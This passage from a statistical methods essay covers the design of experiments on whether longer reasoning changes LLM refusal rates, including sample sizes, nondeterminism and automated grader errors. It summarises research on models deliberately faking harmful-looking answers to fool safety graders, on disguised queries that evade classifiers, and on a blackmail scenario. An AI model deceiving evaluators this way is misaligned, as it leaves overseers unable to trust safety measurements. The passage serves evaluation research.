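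The evidence is clearer for individual prompts. For one prompt, the five traces from the Llama model had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all the answers from a given trace scored the same. This pattern would very rarely arise by chance.

### Why 64 answers can count as eight

Suppose an experimenter samples $M$ traces for a prompt and $N$ answers from each. The average for one trace can miss the prompt's true refusal rate because that trace's $q$ is unusually high or low, and because $N$ answers measure $q$ imperfectly. These errors have variances $\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}/N$. Averaging over $M$ independent traces divides both by $M$:

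$$\text{Var}(\text{estimated rate}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{MN}.$$

More answers per trace shrink only the second term.

In the most extreme case, half of a prompt's traces always end in refusal and the other half never do. Then $\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}$ is 0.25 and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is 0. With eight traces and eight answers from each, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/8} = 0.18$. An experimenter who treats the 64 answers as independent calculates $\sqrt{0.25/64} = 0.06$.

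Because of this error, the supposed 95% confidence interval contains the true rate of 50% only if exactly four of the eight traces lead to refusal, which happens 27% of the time. If the experimenter compares two trace lengths and length has no effect, the usual test still gives a significant difference in 45% of experiments instead of 5%.

Most prompts are less extreme. Let $\rho$ be the share of a prompt's variance that lies between traces, $\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}+\sigma^2_{\text{answer}})$. Rearranging the formula above shows that the variance is larger than it would be with $MN$ independent answers by a factor of

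$$1 + (N-1)\rho,$$

which statisticians call the design effect. With eight answers per trace and $\rho = 0.3$, it is 3.1, so 64 answers are worth about 21 independent ones. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth eight.

### How many answers to sample from each trace

An answer is usually cheaper than a trace, so extra answers may still be worth having. If a trace costs $c_{\text{trace}}$ and an answer $c_{\text{answer}}$, the total cost is $M(c_{\text{trace}} + N c_{\text{answer}})$. Minimizing the variance for a fixed cost gives

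$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{trace}}}{c_{\text{answer}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}}}.$$

Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens and an answer has 400, so a trace takes five times as many tokens to generate. If 80% of the variance lies between traces, the best number of answers per trace is 1.1. If 50% does, the best number is 2.2, and if only 20% does, it is 4.5. For a model like GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers hardly vary once the trace is fixed, a second answer from the same trace adds almost no information. The experimenter still needs a small pilot with at least two answers per trace, because one answer per trace can't separate the variance between traces from the variance within them.

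The formula also shows how the number of traces limits intervention experiments. An experimenter who edits a single trace and samples 100 continuations gets a precise result for that trace, but still has a sample of only one trace.

When an experiment covers many prompts, answers to the same prompt form a group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for these groups. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. (This factor comes from different questions about one passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements Miller's methods, incorrectly links it to repeated sampling of the same item.) If every prompt has the same number of answers, the experimenter can average the answers to each prompt and compute the standard error from those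 averages. This standard error includes all three layers of variation.

### Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%

Suppose longer reasoning raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 15%. To detect this 80% of the time with the usual 5% significance threshold, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

independent traces, each from its own prompt. If the experimenter takes eight answers from each trace and half the variance lies between traces, the design effect is 4.5, so each condition needs about 3,070 answers from 384 traces.

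Using the same prompts at both lengths reduces these numbers, because a prompt that the model always refuses adds nothing to the difference. This is pairing by prompt. Suppose the model always refuses 80% of the prompts, while on the other 20% longer reasoning raises compliance from 50% to 75%. The averages are again 10% and 15%. With $K$ traces per prompt at each length and one answer per trace, the bracket in the formula becomes

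$$\text{Var}(\text{true change per prompt}) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{short}} + \sigma^2_{\text{long}}}{K} = 0.01 + \frac{0.05 + 0.0375}{K},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{short}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{long}}$ are the average variances within a prompt at each length. Miller gives the same formula for comparing two models.

| Design | Prompts needed | Traces per length |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts at each length | 683 per length | 683 |
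| Same prompts, 1 trace per length | 306 | 306 |
| Same prompts, 5 traces per length | 86 | 432 |
| Same prompts, 10 traces per length | 59 | 589 |

Pairing cuts the number of samples needed by more than half. Sampling more traces per prompt requires fewer prompts but more traces overall, which is worthwhile if good prompts are scarce. With only 59 prompts, about 12 would be contested, so the calculation is approximate.

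Measurements on real benchmarks show similar gains from pairing and repeated sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated sampling lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a refusal experiment, both conditions use the same model, so their results should be at least as strongly correlated as those of two different models. If both conditions start from the same partial trace, the experimenter can also pair by trace.

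### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how many prompts are contested in practice. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0, the model always takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding.) The label (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

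The changes were concentrated in ambiguous requests. Among requests for copyrighted material, 89% had less than 80% agreement across runs, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Any average over a standard set of harmful prompts therefore includes many prompts that contribute almost nothing to a comparison of lengths.

The share of prompts that change also depends on how many times the experimenter runs each one. A prompt with a 2% chance of an unusual label on each run has a 10% chance of showing a change within five runs and a 33% chance within 20. Shares from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

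For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95.1% of the time. The majority includes the runs being checked, which slightly inflates these figures. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, but that advice is for finding the majority label, not for measuring changes in how often a model complies. If longer reasoning raises compliance on a prompt from 5% to 35%, the majority label is refusal at both lengths, and three runs will often miss the change.

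Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation. In Larsen's study, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label at temperature 0, partly because of noise in the grader. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of the prompts.

This variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which depends on the hardware and on how many requests are processed together (the batch size). When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference decides which one the model writes, and all the text after it can change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can give different text depending on whether the model processes it alone or in a batch. The company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation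 in online services to changes in server load, which change the batch size. The number format also affects the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six small models in two common 16-bit formats, and between 49% and 100% of the prompts gave different outputs.

Long reasoning increases this variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. Its response length on a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 200 or less for the two models that don't reason before answering. The variation in AIME accuracy disappeared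 with 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding differences can change a model's output even under greedy decoding, so a single greedy run gives only one of several possible lengths and outcomes. Long traces also take more memory, so an experimenter may run them in smaller batches than short ones, which makes the setup differ between conditions. Nobody has shown that rounding favors refusal or compliance, so this difference probably adds more noise than bias, but running both lengths on the same setup avoids it. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a normal temperature, or 32-bit arithmetic when an experimenter must use a single greedy run.

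Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the quantity being measured. In the simplest case, where one token decides the outcome, greedy decoding turns a refusal rate of 55% into 100% and one of 45% into 0%. A 10-point change then looks like a complete reversal, while a fall from 95% to 55% doesn't show up.

### Choosing cases by their noisy results

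Suppose a model refuses each prompt in a set 70% of the time, regardless of how long its reasoning is. An experimenter samples eight short traces per prompt and keeps the prompts on which short reasoning "fails", meaning that at most four of the eight runs refuse. About 19% of the prompts meet this condition by chance, and their measured refusal rate is 45%. When the experimenter samples long traces for these prompts, the rate is 70%. Longer reasoning appears to raise refusals by 25 percentage points, though it has no effect. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for extreme results tend to look more ordinary when measured again. New short traces for the selected prompts would also have shown a rate of 70%.

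Selecting contested prompts is still sensible. In the example of a rise from 10% to 15%, using only the contested prompts would reduce the number needed per length from 683 to about 55, even without pairing. But the results used for selection can't also serve as the baseline.

Selection can also make prompts seem more evenly split than they are. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected contested prompts to study how refusals develop. If each of a prompt's five traces always leads to refusal or always leads to compliance, the prompt meets their threshold only when the traces split two to three. A prompt on which half of all traces lead to refusal has a 62.5% chance of such a split, and one on which 15% do has a 16% chance. If a dataset contains 40 prompts of the first type and 400 of the second, about 25 and 65 respectively will pass. Most of the selected prompts would then be ones on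 which only 15% of traces lead to refusal.

The group sampled new rollouts after the selection, so regression to the mean does not explain the large differences between opening sentences. Five more prompts, again with 15 new rollouts per opening, showed similar differences.

The same problem arises when an experimenter looks for the most influential sentence in a trace. Suppose a trace has 50 sentences, the refusal rate is 50%, and no sentence affects it. The experimenter estimates each sentence's effect by comparing 100 rollouts with it and 100 without it. Each estimated difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the largest of the 50 will typically be a rise of about 16 points. If the experimenter calls that sentence decisive and reports its effect from the same rollouts, the reported effect is entirely noise.

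In the comparison by Macar and colleagues, resampled sentences had more effect than handwritten ones. Selection can't easily explain this difference, because both kinds went into the same high-influence positions.

### Why divergence estimates start above zero

Selection isn't the only way to turn noise into an apparent effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the importance scores of Macar's group can't be negative, so errors in the estimated outcome rates don't cancel out. Even when a sentence has no effect, the estimate is almost always above zero. For $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ rollouts, with natural logarithms and a reference distribution that is known exactly, the average excess is roughly

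$$\frac{k-1}{2n}.$$

With the six outcomes in the blackmail scenario and 100 rollouts, that is 0.025. With 10 rollouts it is 0.25. If the reference also comes from $n$ rollouts, the excess roughly doubles. (The approximation assumes that every outcome occurs reasonably often, and the excess is smaller when nearly all rollouts end the same way.)

This bias raises scores, so it can't explain the tiny scores of 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences about survival. It could contribute to the high scores for planning sentences, because the stricter version of the importance score uses only rollouts in which the removed idea never returns. Plans tend to return, so fewer rollouts remain and the bias is larger. If 80 of 100 rollouts remained for a survival sentence and 10 for a planning sentence, the formula would give 0.03 and 0.25, even if neither sentence had any effect. These counts are invented, so it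 is unclear how much the bias affects the actual scores.

The upward bias from small samples can also create a false effect of length. Suppose all 100 rollouts finish in the short condition, but only 25 finish in the long condition before reaching the token limit. The expected excess in estimated influence is 0.025 for short traces and 0.10 for long ones, so sentences in long traces seem more influential. Using equal numbers of finished rollouts removes this difference, though the rollouts that finish may still be unusual.

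### Testing many lengths or positions

At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 is significant on average when there is no effect. Across 20 independent comparisons between pairs of lengths, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. With 50 positions in a trace, it is 92%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests controls this risk, but for 20 tests it nearly doubles the number of traces each comparison needs, from about 680 to 1,300 in the earlier example. Choosing one comparison in advance, such as a trend across all lengths, needs fewer traces.

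Ri and colleagues tested many points where traces switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Depending on the model, 87% to 98% of the significant results moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, and the other 2% to 13% moved it the opposite way. If false positives go either way equally often, they make up at most about twice that opposite share, or 4% to 26% of the significant results, so most of the effects are probably real.

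### How noise hides an effect

Small experiments usually miss modest effects. With 100 independent traces per length, an experiment has only a 19% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 15%. In the other 81% of cases, the experimenter may report that length makes no difference. To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 9 percentage points, nearly double the true difference of 5, so experiments that detect the effect also overestimate it.

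Averaging can hide an effect even without much noise. In the earlier example, a rise of 25 points on contested prompts became an average of 5 because four fifths of the prompts never changed. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If longer reasoning raises compliance by 20 points on a tenth of the prompts, lowers it by 20 points on another tenth and doesn't change the rest, the average change is zero.

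Converting refusal rates to yes-or-no labels removes information. Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it, and assigned the majority label for each setting. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label. A prompt whose refusal rate fell from 95% to 60% would usually count as unchanged, and a prompt with a true rate of 50% in both settings would change label by chance about half the time. The group also looked at smaller shifts in the refusal rate and again concluded that reasoning didn't improve responses to both harmful and benign prompts at the same time.

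The main measure used by von Recum and colleagues, at least five correct continuations out of eight, can also miss a real loss of accuracy. If an edit lowers the chance of a correct answer from 100% to 90% on every problem, the model still passes 99.5% of the time, so its robustness could still be described as "near-perfect". Under their strictest measure, which requires all eight to be correct, it would pass only 43% of the time.

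### What 8 to 100 rollouts can resolve

Published experiments use very different numbers of rollouts. Von Recum's group sampled eight continuations per edited trace, and Ri's group sampled eight answers per cut. Yamaguchi's group used 10 rollouts per cut and 15 per opening sentence. Ri's group used 32 to compare reasoning with no reasoning, and 100 around each change of direction, and Macar's group also used 100 per sentence. The table shows what each number can resolve for one prompt or one position, if the rollouts are independent:

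| Rollouts | 95% margin at a true rate of 50% | Highest rate that fits zero observed cases | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points | 31% | about 57 points |
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% | about 53 points |
| 15 | ±25 points | 18% | about 46 points |
| 32 | ±17 points | 9% | about 33 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% | about 19 points |

The third column gives a one-sided 95% limit. The last column assumes two rates on either side of 50%, and its figures for 8 to 15 rollouts are rough and somewhat optimistic.

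Eight rollouts can distinguish a prompt that the model nearly always refuses from one that it nearly always answers, but they can show little else. Eight were enough for the study of seven edits because it averaged over 600 mathematics problems and made no claims about individual problems. Fifteen rollouts clearly separated the opening sentences with extreme scores. They were too few to rank the two sentences that scored 0.98 and 0.87, since the lower score alone has a standard error of about 0.09.

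Even 100 rollouts per position are too few to reliably detect a 10-point change. To study a type of sentence in general, it is often better to spread the rollouts over more traces. Macar's group used both approaches. In its blackmail analysis, it resampled a few traces many times. In a separate study of how a model judges job applications, the group generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled each trace only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces.

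Suppose a type of sentence has an effect on the refusal rate that varies between traces with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Comparing 100 rollouts with the sentence and 100 without it in each of 20 traces takes 4,000 rollouts and gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the average effect. Comparing one rollout with the sentence and one without it in each of 500 traces takes 1,000 rollouts and gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The second design is almost as precise with a quarter of the rollouts, though it reveals very little about any single trace.

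## Automated refusal graders on long outputs

Experiments with thousands of answers need an automated grader. If the grader makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones, those mistakes can look like an effect of reasoning length. More rollouts reduce random error, but they don't help if the grader mislabels the same kind of answer every time.

### Four kinds of grader

A keyword rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The rule takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same label, but it ignores the rest of the answer.

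A safety classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples. Llama Guard labels a response as safe or unsafe. WildGuard also labels whether the response is a refusal, which needs a separate label because a harmless response may still answer the request.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows written grading instructions. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) told two such judges to choose exactly one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

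A graded rubric gives a score instead of a label. With the StrongREJECT rubric, a judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The average score depends on how often the model complies and how detailed its help is. Suppose a model complies with 20% of requests at both reasoning lengths, but its compliant answers score 0.5 after short reasoning and 0.8 after long reasoning. The average rises from 0.10 to 0.16, although the refusal rate is the same.

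Keyword rules can badly misjudge how safe a model's answers are. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four large models to risky Chinese queries, most of which were disguised in some way. About 76% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers were safe, but only 11% were both safe and worded as a refusal. A rule that treats every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful compliance would mislabel about 85% of the model's safe answers. Kimi-K2.5 used refusal phrases nearly three times as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 (31.7% against 11.9%), yet it gave more unsafe answers (28.4% against 23.6%).

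### Grading the answer or the reasoning as well

Most graders see the request and the final answer. Ri and colleagues graded only the answer, and for GPT-OSS-20B they first removed everything outside the model's final channel. If a grader also reads the trace, length affects the label directly, as it did for Wu and colleagues. For example, a model might consider in its trace how a burglar would open a padlock, then refuse to help.

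Grading only the answer doesn't fully solve this, because a model with an empty trace may reason in its answer instead. The condition with the shortest traces can then have the longest answers.

Token limits can have the opposite effect. When a trace reached 16,384 tokens, Ri's group closed it and allowed up to 1,024 tokens for the answer. This affected at most 0.88% of the original models' runs, so it hardly matters there. In an experiment with tight caps, the same rule would limit answers in most short-reasoning runs but few long ones.

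### Why long answers are hard to label

A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" is easy to grade. A long answer is harder to grade because it can contain a refusal, background, warnings and usable help in any order. For example, the model might answer the padlock question like this: "I'm sorry, I can't help anyone break into a shed. If it is yours, close the bolt cutters over the shackle and squeeze." A keyword rule would label this answer a refusal, even though it explains how to cut the padlock.

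*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies such cases by content. An answer counts as compliance if it substantially helps with the unsafe request, even if it begins with a refusal or an ethical disclaimer. Everything else counts as refusal, including an answer that begins with "Sure" but never helps. The researchers collected more than 7,000 human labels and used some of them to train small graders. Graders with about 7 billion parameters reached over 80% agreement with people, about as good as much larger models. This is an overall figure, so agreement could be lower on long answers.

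Other graders have no such rule. Hasan and Biswas's instructions to their judges define refusal as declining and unsafe compliance as assisting, so an answer that declines and then assists fits both. An answer that helps and then adds a page of warnings causes a similar problem, because one judge may rate it safe because of the warnings and another may ignore them.

A partial refusal gives general background instead of what the user asked for, such as the history of explosives instead of a bomb recipe. One grader may count this as a refusal and another as safe compliance. Neither label means the model gave dangerous help, but an experimenter who counts every non-refusal as compliance will get different compliance rates from the two graders.

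Full refusals can be long too. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. In their example, the answer explains what email spoofing is and how phishers use it before it declines to help. A keyword rule that checks only the first sentence would miss the refusal, and a classifier might flag the answer because it describes the crime.

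Graders also have a maximum input length. Suppose a 3,000-token answer opens with a long discussion of the risks and gives instructions at the end. A grader limited to the first 2,000 tokens would miss the instructions and might label the answer a refusal. Including the reasoning trace in the grader's input makes this more likely, because the trace can use up the limit before the answer begins.

### Answers that sound harmful but contain nothing usable

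A detailed answer can look like compliance but be useless to the person who asked. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told more than 80 models to answer clearly harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but was deliberately flawed. One model, QwQ-32B, described how to synthesize two chemicals that don't exist.

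Eight graders then scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Fake answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.909. The StrongREJECT rubric, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, gave them 0.975, although its designers meant it to distinguish usable help from mere willingness. Llama Guard gave the lowest score, 0.773, but the researchers attribute its better results to a general tendency to miss harmful content. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, so a better judge may not solve the problem if the model it grades has also improved.

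Those models were following an instruction to fake. In another test, the researchers let each model choose whether to fake an answer, refuse or comply, and showed it an example of each. One model's results show how this could distort a study of reasoning:

| Qwen3-32B | Faked | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 19.4% | 0.9% | 79.8% |
| Without reasoning | 5.1% | 1.0% | 93.9% |

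A grader that counted all fake compliance as real would report 20.3% compliance with reasoning and 6.1% without it. Reasoning would appear to triple harmful compliance, while real compliance stayed at about 1%. However, these figures come from the most extreme of four Qwen3 models. The three smaller models faked compliance less often with reasoning, and the average difference across all four was not statistically significant. The prompt also offered faking as an option, unlike an ordinary harmful request.

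Letting the grader read the reasoning trace can help it detect deliberately wrong answers. Panfilov and colleagues had GPT-5 look for such answers by reading models' reasoning and answers to mathematics problems with harmful themes. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 96 out of 100 for QwQ-32B and 0 for the two smallest Qwen3 models. The researchers think GPT-5 succeeded where the model had written down its intention to deceive, which would limit the method to models that do so.

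### How well graders agree

Hasan and Biswas compared their two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, on answers from 21 open models. The judges agreed closely about refusals of harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.990 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 8.61% with one judge and 8.71% with the other.

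The correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. Most disagreements involved partial disclaimers, indirect help, or help that followed a safety warning.

Refusal experiments mostly use harmful prompts, so the close agreement on harmless ones offers only limited reassurance. A model probably either clearly answers a harmless question or clearly refuses it, which makes the response easy to label. The low correlation may also have a statistical cause, because many of the models had harmful compliance rates near zero, where a few disputed answers can change the correlation.

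One of the two researchers also read 50 answers that the paper describes as disagreement cases. The researcher's labels matched the Llama judge's in 47 cases and the Qwen judge's in 41, a total of 88 matches. If the judges had disagreed in every case, the total could have been at most 50, because each human label could match only one judge, so it is unclear what this check measured.

Abu Shairah and colleagues compared a prompted judge with Llama Guard 3 on answers to 550 harmful questions. The answers came from their three models with long refusals, after the researchers had tried to disable refusal by removing an internal signal that drives it:

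| Model | Refusals, prompted judge | Refusals, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 96.7% | 89.3% |

The paper reports differences of at most 4 percentage points, but the last one is 7.4 points, or about 41 answers. The two graders also rank the models in opposite order. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell which grader is right. The graders could disagree on even more individual answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

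None of these comparisons separates long answers from short ones. Hasan and Biswas break down their results by benchmark and demographic group, Yang and colleagues by topic and type of disguise, and the comparison with Llama Guard 3 covers only models trained to write long refusals. There is therefore little direct evidence that length increases grading errors. The indirect argument is that graders disagree most about mixed answers, and a long answer can more easily be mixed.

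A direct test would add harmless text to refusals and harmful answers and count how often the labels changed. An easier first step would be to sort the classifiers' errors by answer length in the data that Yang's group published, which includes the answers, the reference labels and the output of seven safety classifiers.

### From grading errors to observed rates

Let $p$ be the true compliance rate. A grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of truly compliant answers that it labels as compliance. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of true refusals that it labels as compliance. The rate that the experimenter observes is

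$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

Yang and colleagues measured both error rates for their seven classifiers on the disguised queries. They asked whether an answer was unsafe rather than whether the model complied, but the arithmetic is the same. By their reference labels, 20.1% of the answers were unsafe. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to their figures:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | False positives | Observed rate if the true rate is 20.1% | Observed change if the true rate rises 10 points |
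|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | +3.5 points |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% | +3.9 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% | +2.0 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed answers count as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | +3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed answers count as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24.0% | +4.5 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% | +2.0 |
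| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% | +5.1 |

The observed rate ranges from 7% to 64% for the same answers. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the true rate mainly because it misses about as many unsafe answers as it wrongly flags safe ones.

The last column applies to a grader that is equally inaccurate at every length. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by $s - f$. With WildGuard, a real change of 10 points appears as 2, which takes far more samples to detect. PolyGuard flags safe answers more often than unsafe ones, so a real increase in unsafe answers would lower its observed rate.

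These classifiers would probably do better on ordinary English refusals. The queries were in Chinese and deliberately disguised, and on undisguised queries most of the classifiers disagreed with the reference labels much less often. Models also produced most of those reference labels. When three strong models agreed on an answer's label, the researchers accepted it, and experts checked only 20% of these cases. Mistakes shared by the three models and the classifiers would mostly go unnoticed.

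### How grading errors create or hide an effect of length

If the error rates depend on length, the observed difference can be wrong in either direction. Here are two invented examples:

| Example | Outputs | True compliance | Sensitivity | False positives | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False effect | Short | 20% | 0.90 | 5% | 22% |
| False effect | Long | 20% | 0.90 | 15% | 30% |
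| Hidden effect | Short | 20% | 0.90 | 5% | 22% |
| Hidden effect | Long | 30% | 0.60 | 5% | 21.5% |

In the first example, the model complies equally often at both lengths. The grader mislabels more of the long refusals as compliance, perhaps because they describe the harmful topic before declining. Observed compliance therefore rises by 8 points, so longer reasoning appears to make the model less safe.

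In the second case, longer reasoning actually raises compliance by 10 points. But the grader misses more of the harmful help in long answers, perhaps because the help comes after several paragraphs of warnings or beyond the grader's input limit. The observed rates are almost identical, so the experimenter concludes that length has no effect.

### Correcting the observed rates

If the experimenter knows the grader's error rates, solving the formula for the true rate gives

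$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the first example, it gives $(0.22 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 20\%$ for short outputs and $(0.30 - 0.15)/(0.90 - 0.15) = 20\%$ for long ones, so the false effect disappears. In the second example, it gives $(0.215 - 0.05)/(0.60 - 0.05) = 30\%$ for long outputs, which recovers the real effect.

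This correction works only if the experimenter measures the error rates separately in each length band. Suppose the experimenter in the first example pools all the outputs and finds an average false-positive rate of 10%. The corrected rates are then 15% for short outputs and 25% for long ones. The correction has increased the false effect from 8 points to 10 and made it look more trustworthy.

To measure the error rates, people have to label a random sample of answers in each band, ideally without knowing which condition an answer came from. Checking only the answers on which two graders disagree misses every answer that both got wrong. If the conditions also use different edits or requests, each combination needs its own sample. The seven classifiers' error rates varied greatly with the type of disguise, and edits to a trace may change an answer's style just as much.

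Human labels add their own uncertainty. If the experimenter estimates the 15% false-positive rate from 100 long refusals, its standard error is 3.6 percentage points, which adds about 3.8 points to the standard error of the corrected compliance rate. When $s$ and $f$ are close, the denominator is small and the correction magnifies every error. The labellers also need relevant knowledge because, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, a non-expert can't tell whether a chemical recipe would work.

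### Why a vote doesn't remove shared errors

Many researchers combine several graders in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Ri's group used the classifiers WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. For a yes-or-no label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three of the four classified it as one, so a tie counted as compliance.

Requiring at least three of four classifiers to flag a refusal can widen the gap in detection rates between short and long outputs. Suppose each classifier detects 90% of short refusals but only 70% of long ones, and their errors are independent. The rule then detects 95% of short refusals and 65% of long ones, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. The missed refusals are counted as compliance.

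For some results, Ri and colleagues instead used the fraction of classifiers that called an answer a refusal. This may explain why they report compliance under 2% in the text for GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning on two benchmarks of harmful requests, but 3.7% to 11.1% in the table, which uses fractions. If one classifier in four labels a refusal as compliance, that answer adds 0.25 to the compliance total under the fractional method and nothing under the vote.

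A majority vote among graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 30% of harmful answers independently, the vote misses about 22%. If they all miss the same answers, the vote still misses 30%. Shared errors are likely when the graders were trained on similar examples, have similar input limits or rely on the same surface features.

In the data from Yang and colleagues, one type of disguise asks the model to write lines whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. Each of the seven classifiers caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe answers to these requests. A majority vote needs at least four of them to catch the same answer, so even with the most favorable overlap it would catch no more than about 21%. Shared false alarms are also likely. When the disguise split a harmful sentence into fragments for the model to reassemble, the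 median classifier flagged 42% of the safe answers. Because all the graders can agree on a wrong label, majority votes need to be checked against human labels in each length band, just as a single grader's output does.

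## Controls that separate length from the artifacts

A control is an extra condition that contains either the suspected artifact or the change in length, but not both. No single control covers every threat, so experimenters have to choose controls that suit their procedure.

| Artifact | How it can create a false effect | How it can hide a real one | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests differ in difficulty | Borderline requests get longer traces and fewer refusals | Difficulty shifts refusals in the opposite direction to length | Assigned lengths, or traces grouped by length within each request |
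| Off-policy text | The model rechecks its reasoning after an odd passage | The model ignores the inserted deliberation | On-policy resampling; filler of equal length |
| End markers and answer cues | A cue that changes refusals appears mostly at short caps | The cue offsets the effect of length | Sham edit with the same marker and cue |
| Added words such as "Wait" | Longer traces contain more prompts to reconsider | Reversals in both directions cancel out | Sham edit with the same words; extension without added words |
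| Detection of the edit | Suspicion grows with the size of the edit | The model returns to its usual answer | Detection question after the answer, at every length |
| Chance | Equal conditions differ by several points | A modest difference is not significant | More prompts and traces; clustered errors; fixed analysis plan |
| Grader errors | The grader labels more long refusals as compliance | The grader misses more harmful help in long answers | Grader correction in each length band |

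### Sham edits

In the simplest sham edit, the experimenter cuts the padlock trace after the burglary sentence, restores the model's own remaining sentences and lets it answer. If the restored tokens match the originals, the model receives the same input as in the unedited run, so its refusal rate can differ only by chance or through small rounding differences between runs. A larger gap points to a fault in the procedure, such as software that split the restored text into different tokens or left extra tags in it.

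This version tests the software, not the model's reaction to an edit. To measure that reaction, the sham has to keep every visible part of the real edit except the extra reasoning. For example, if the experimenter extends traces with "Wait," and later closes them, the sham could add "Wait," and close the reasoning immediately.

This sham may exaggerate the disturbance, because a trace that breaks off after "Wait," is odd in a way that a continued trace isn't. It also doesn't control for effects that grow with the amount of inserted text, such as suspicion.

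### Filler of equal length

Adding filler tests whether the content of an addition matters. Suppose 500 tokens of ethical deliberation raise refusals by 8 percentage points, and 500 tokens of neutral filler raise them by 6. Most of the increase then comes from something other than the ethical content, but the experimenter still can't tell whether the cause is the added length or the disruption of inserting text.

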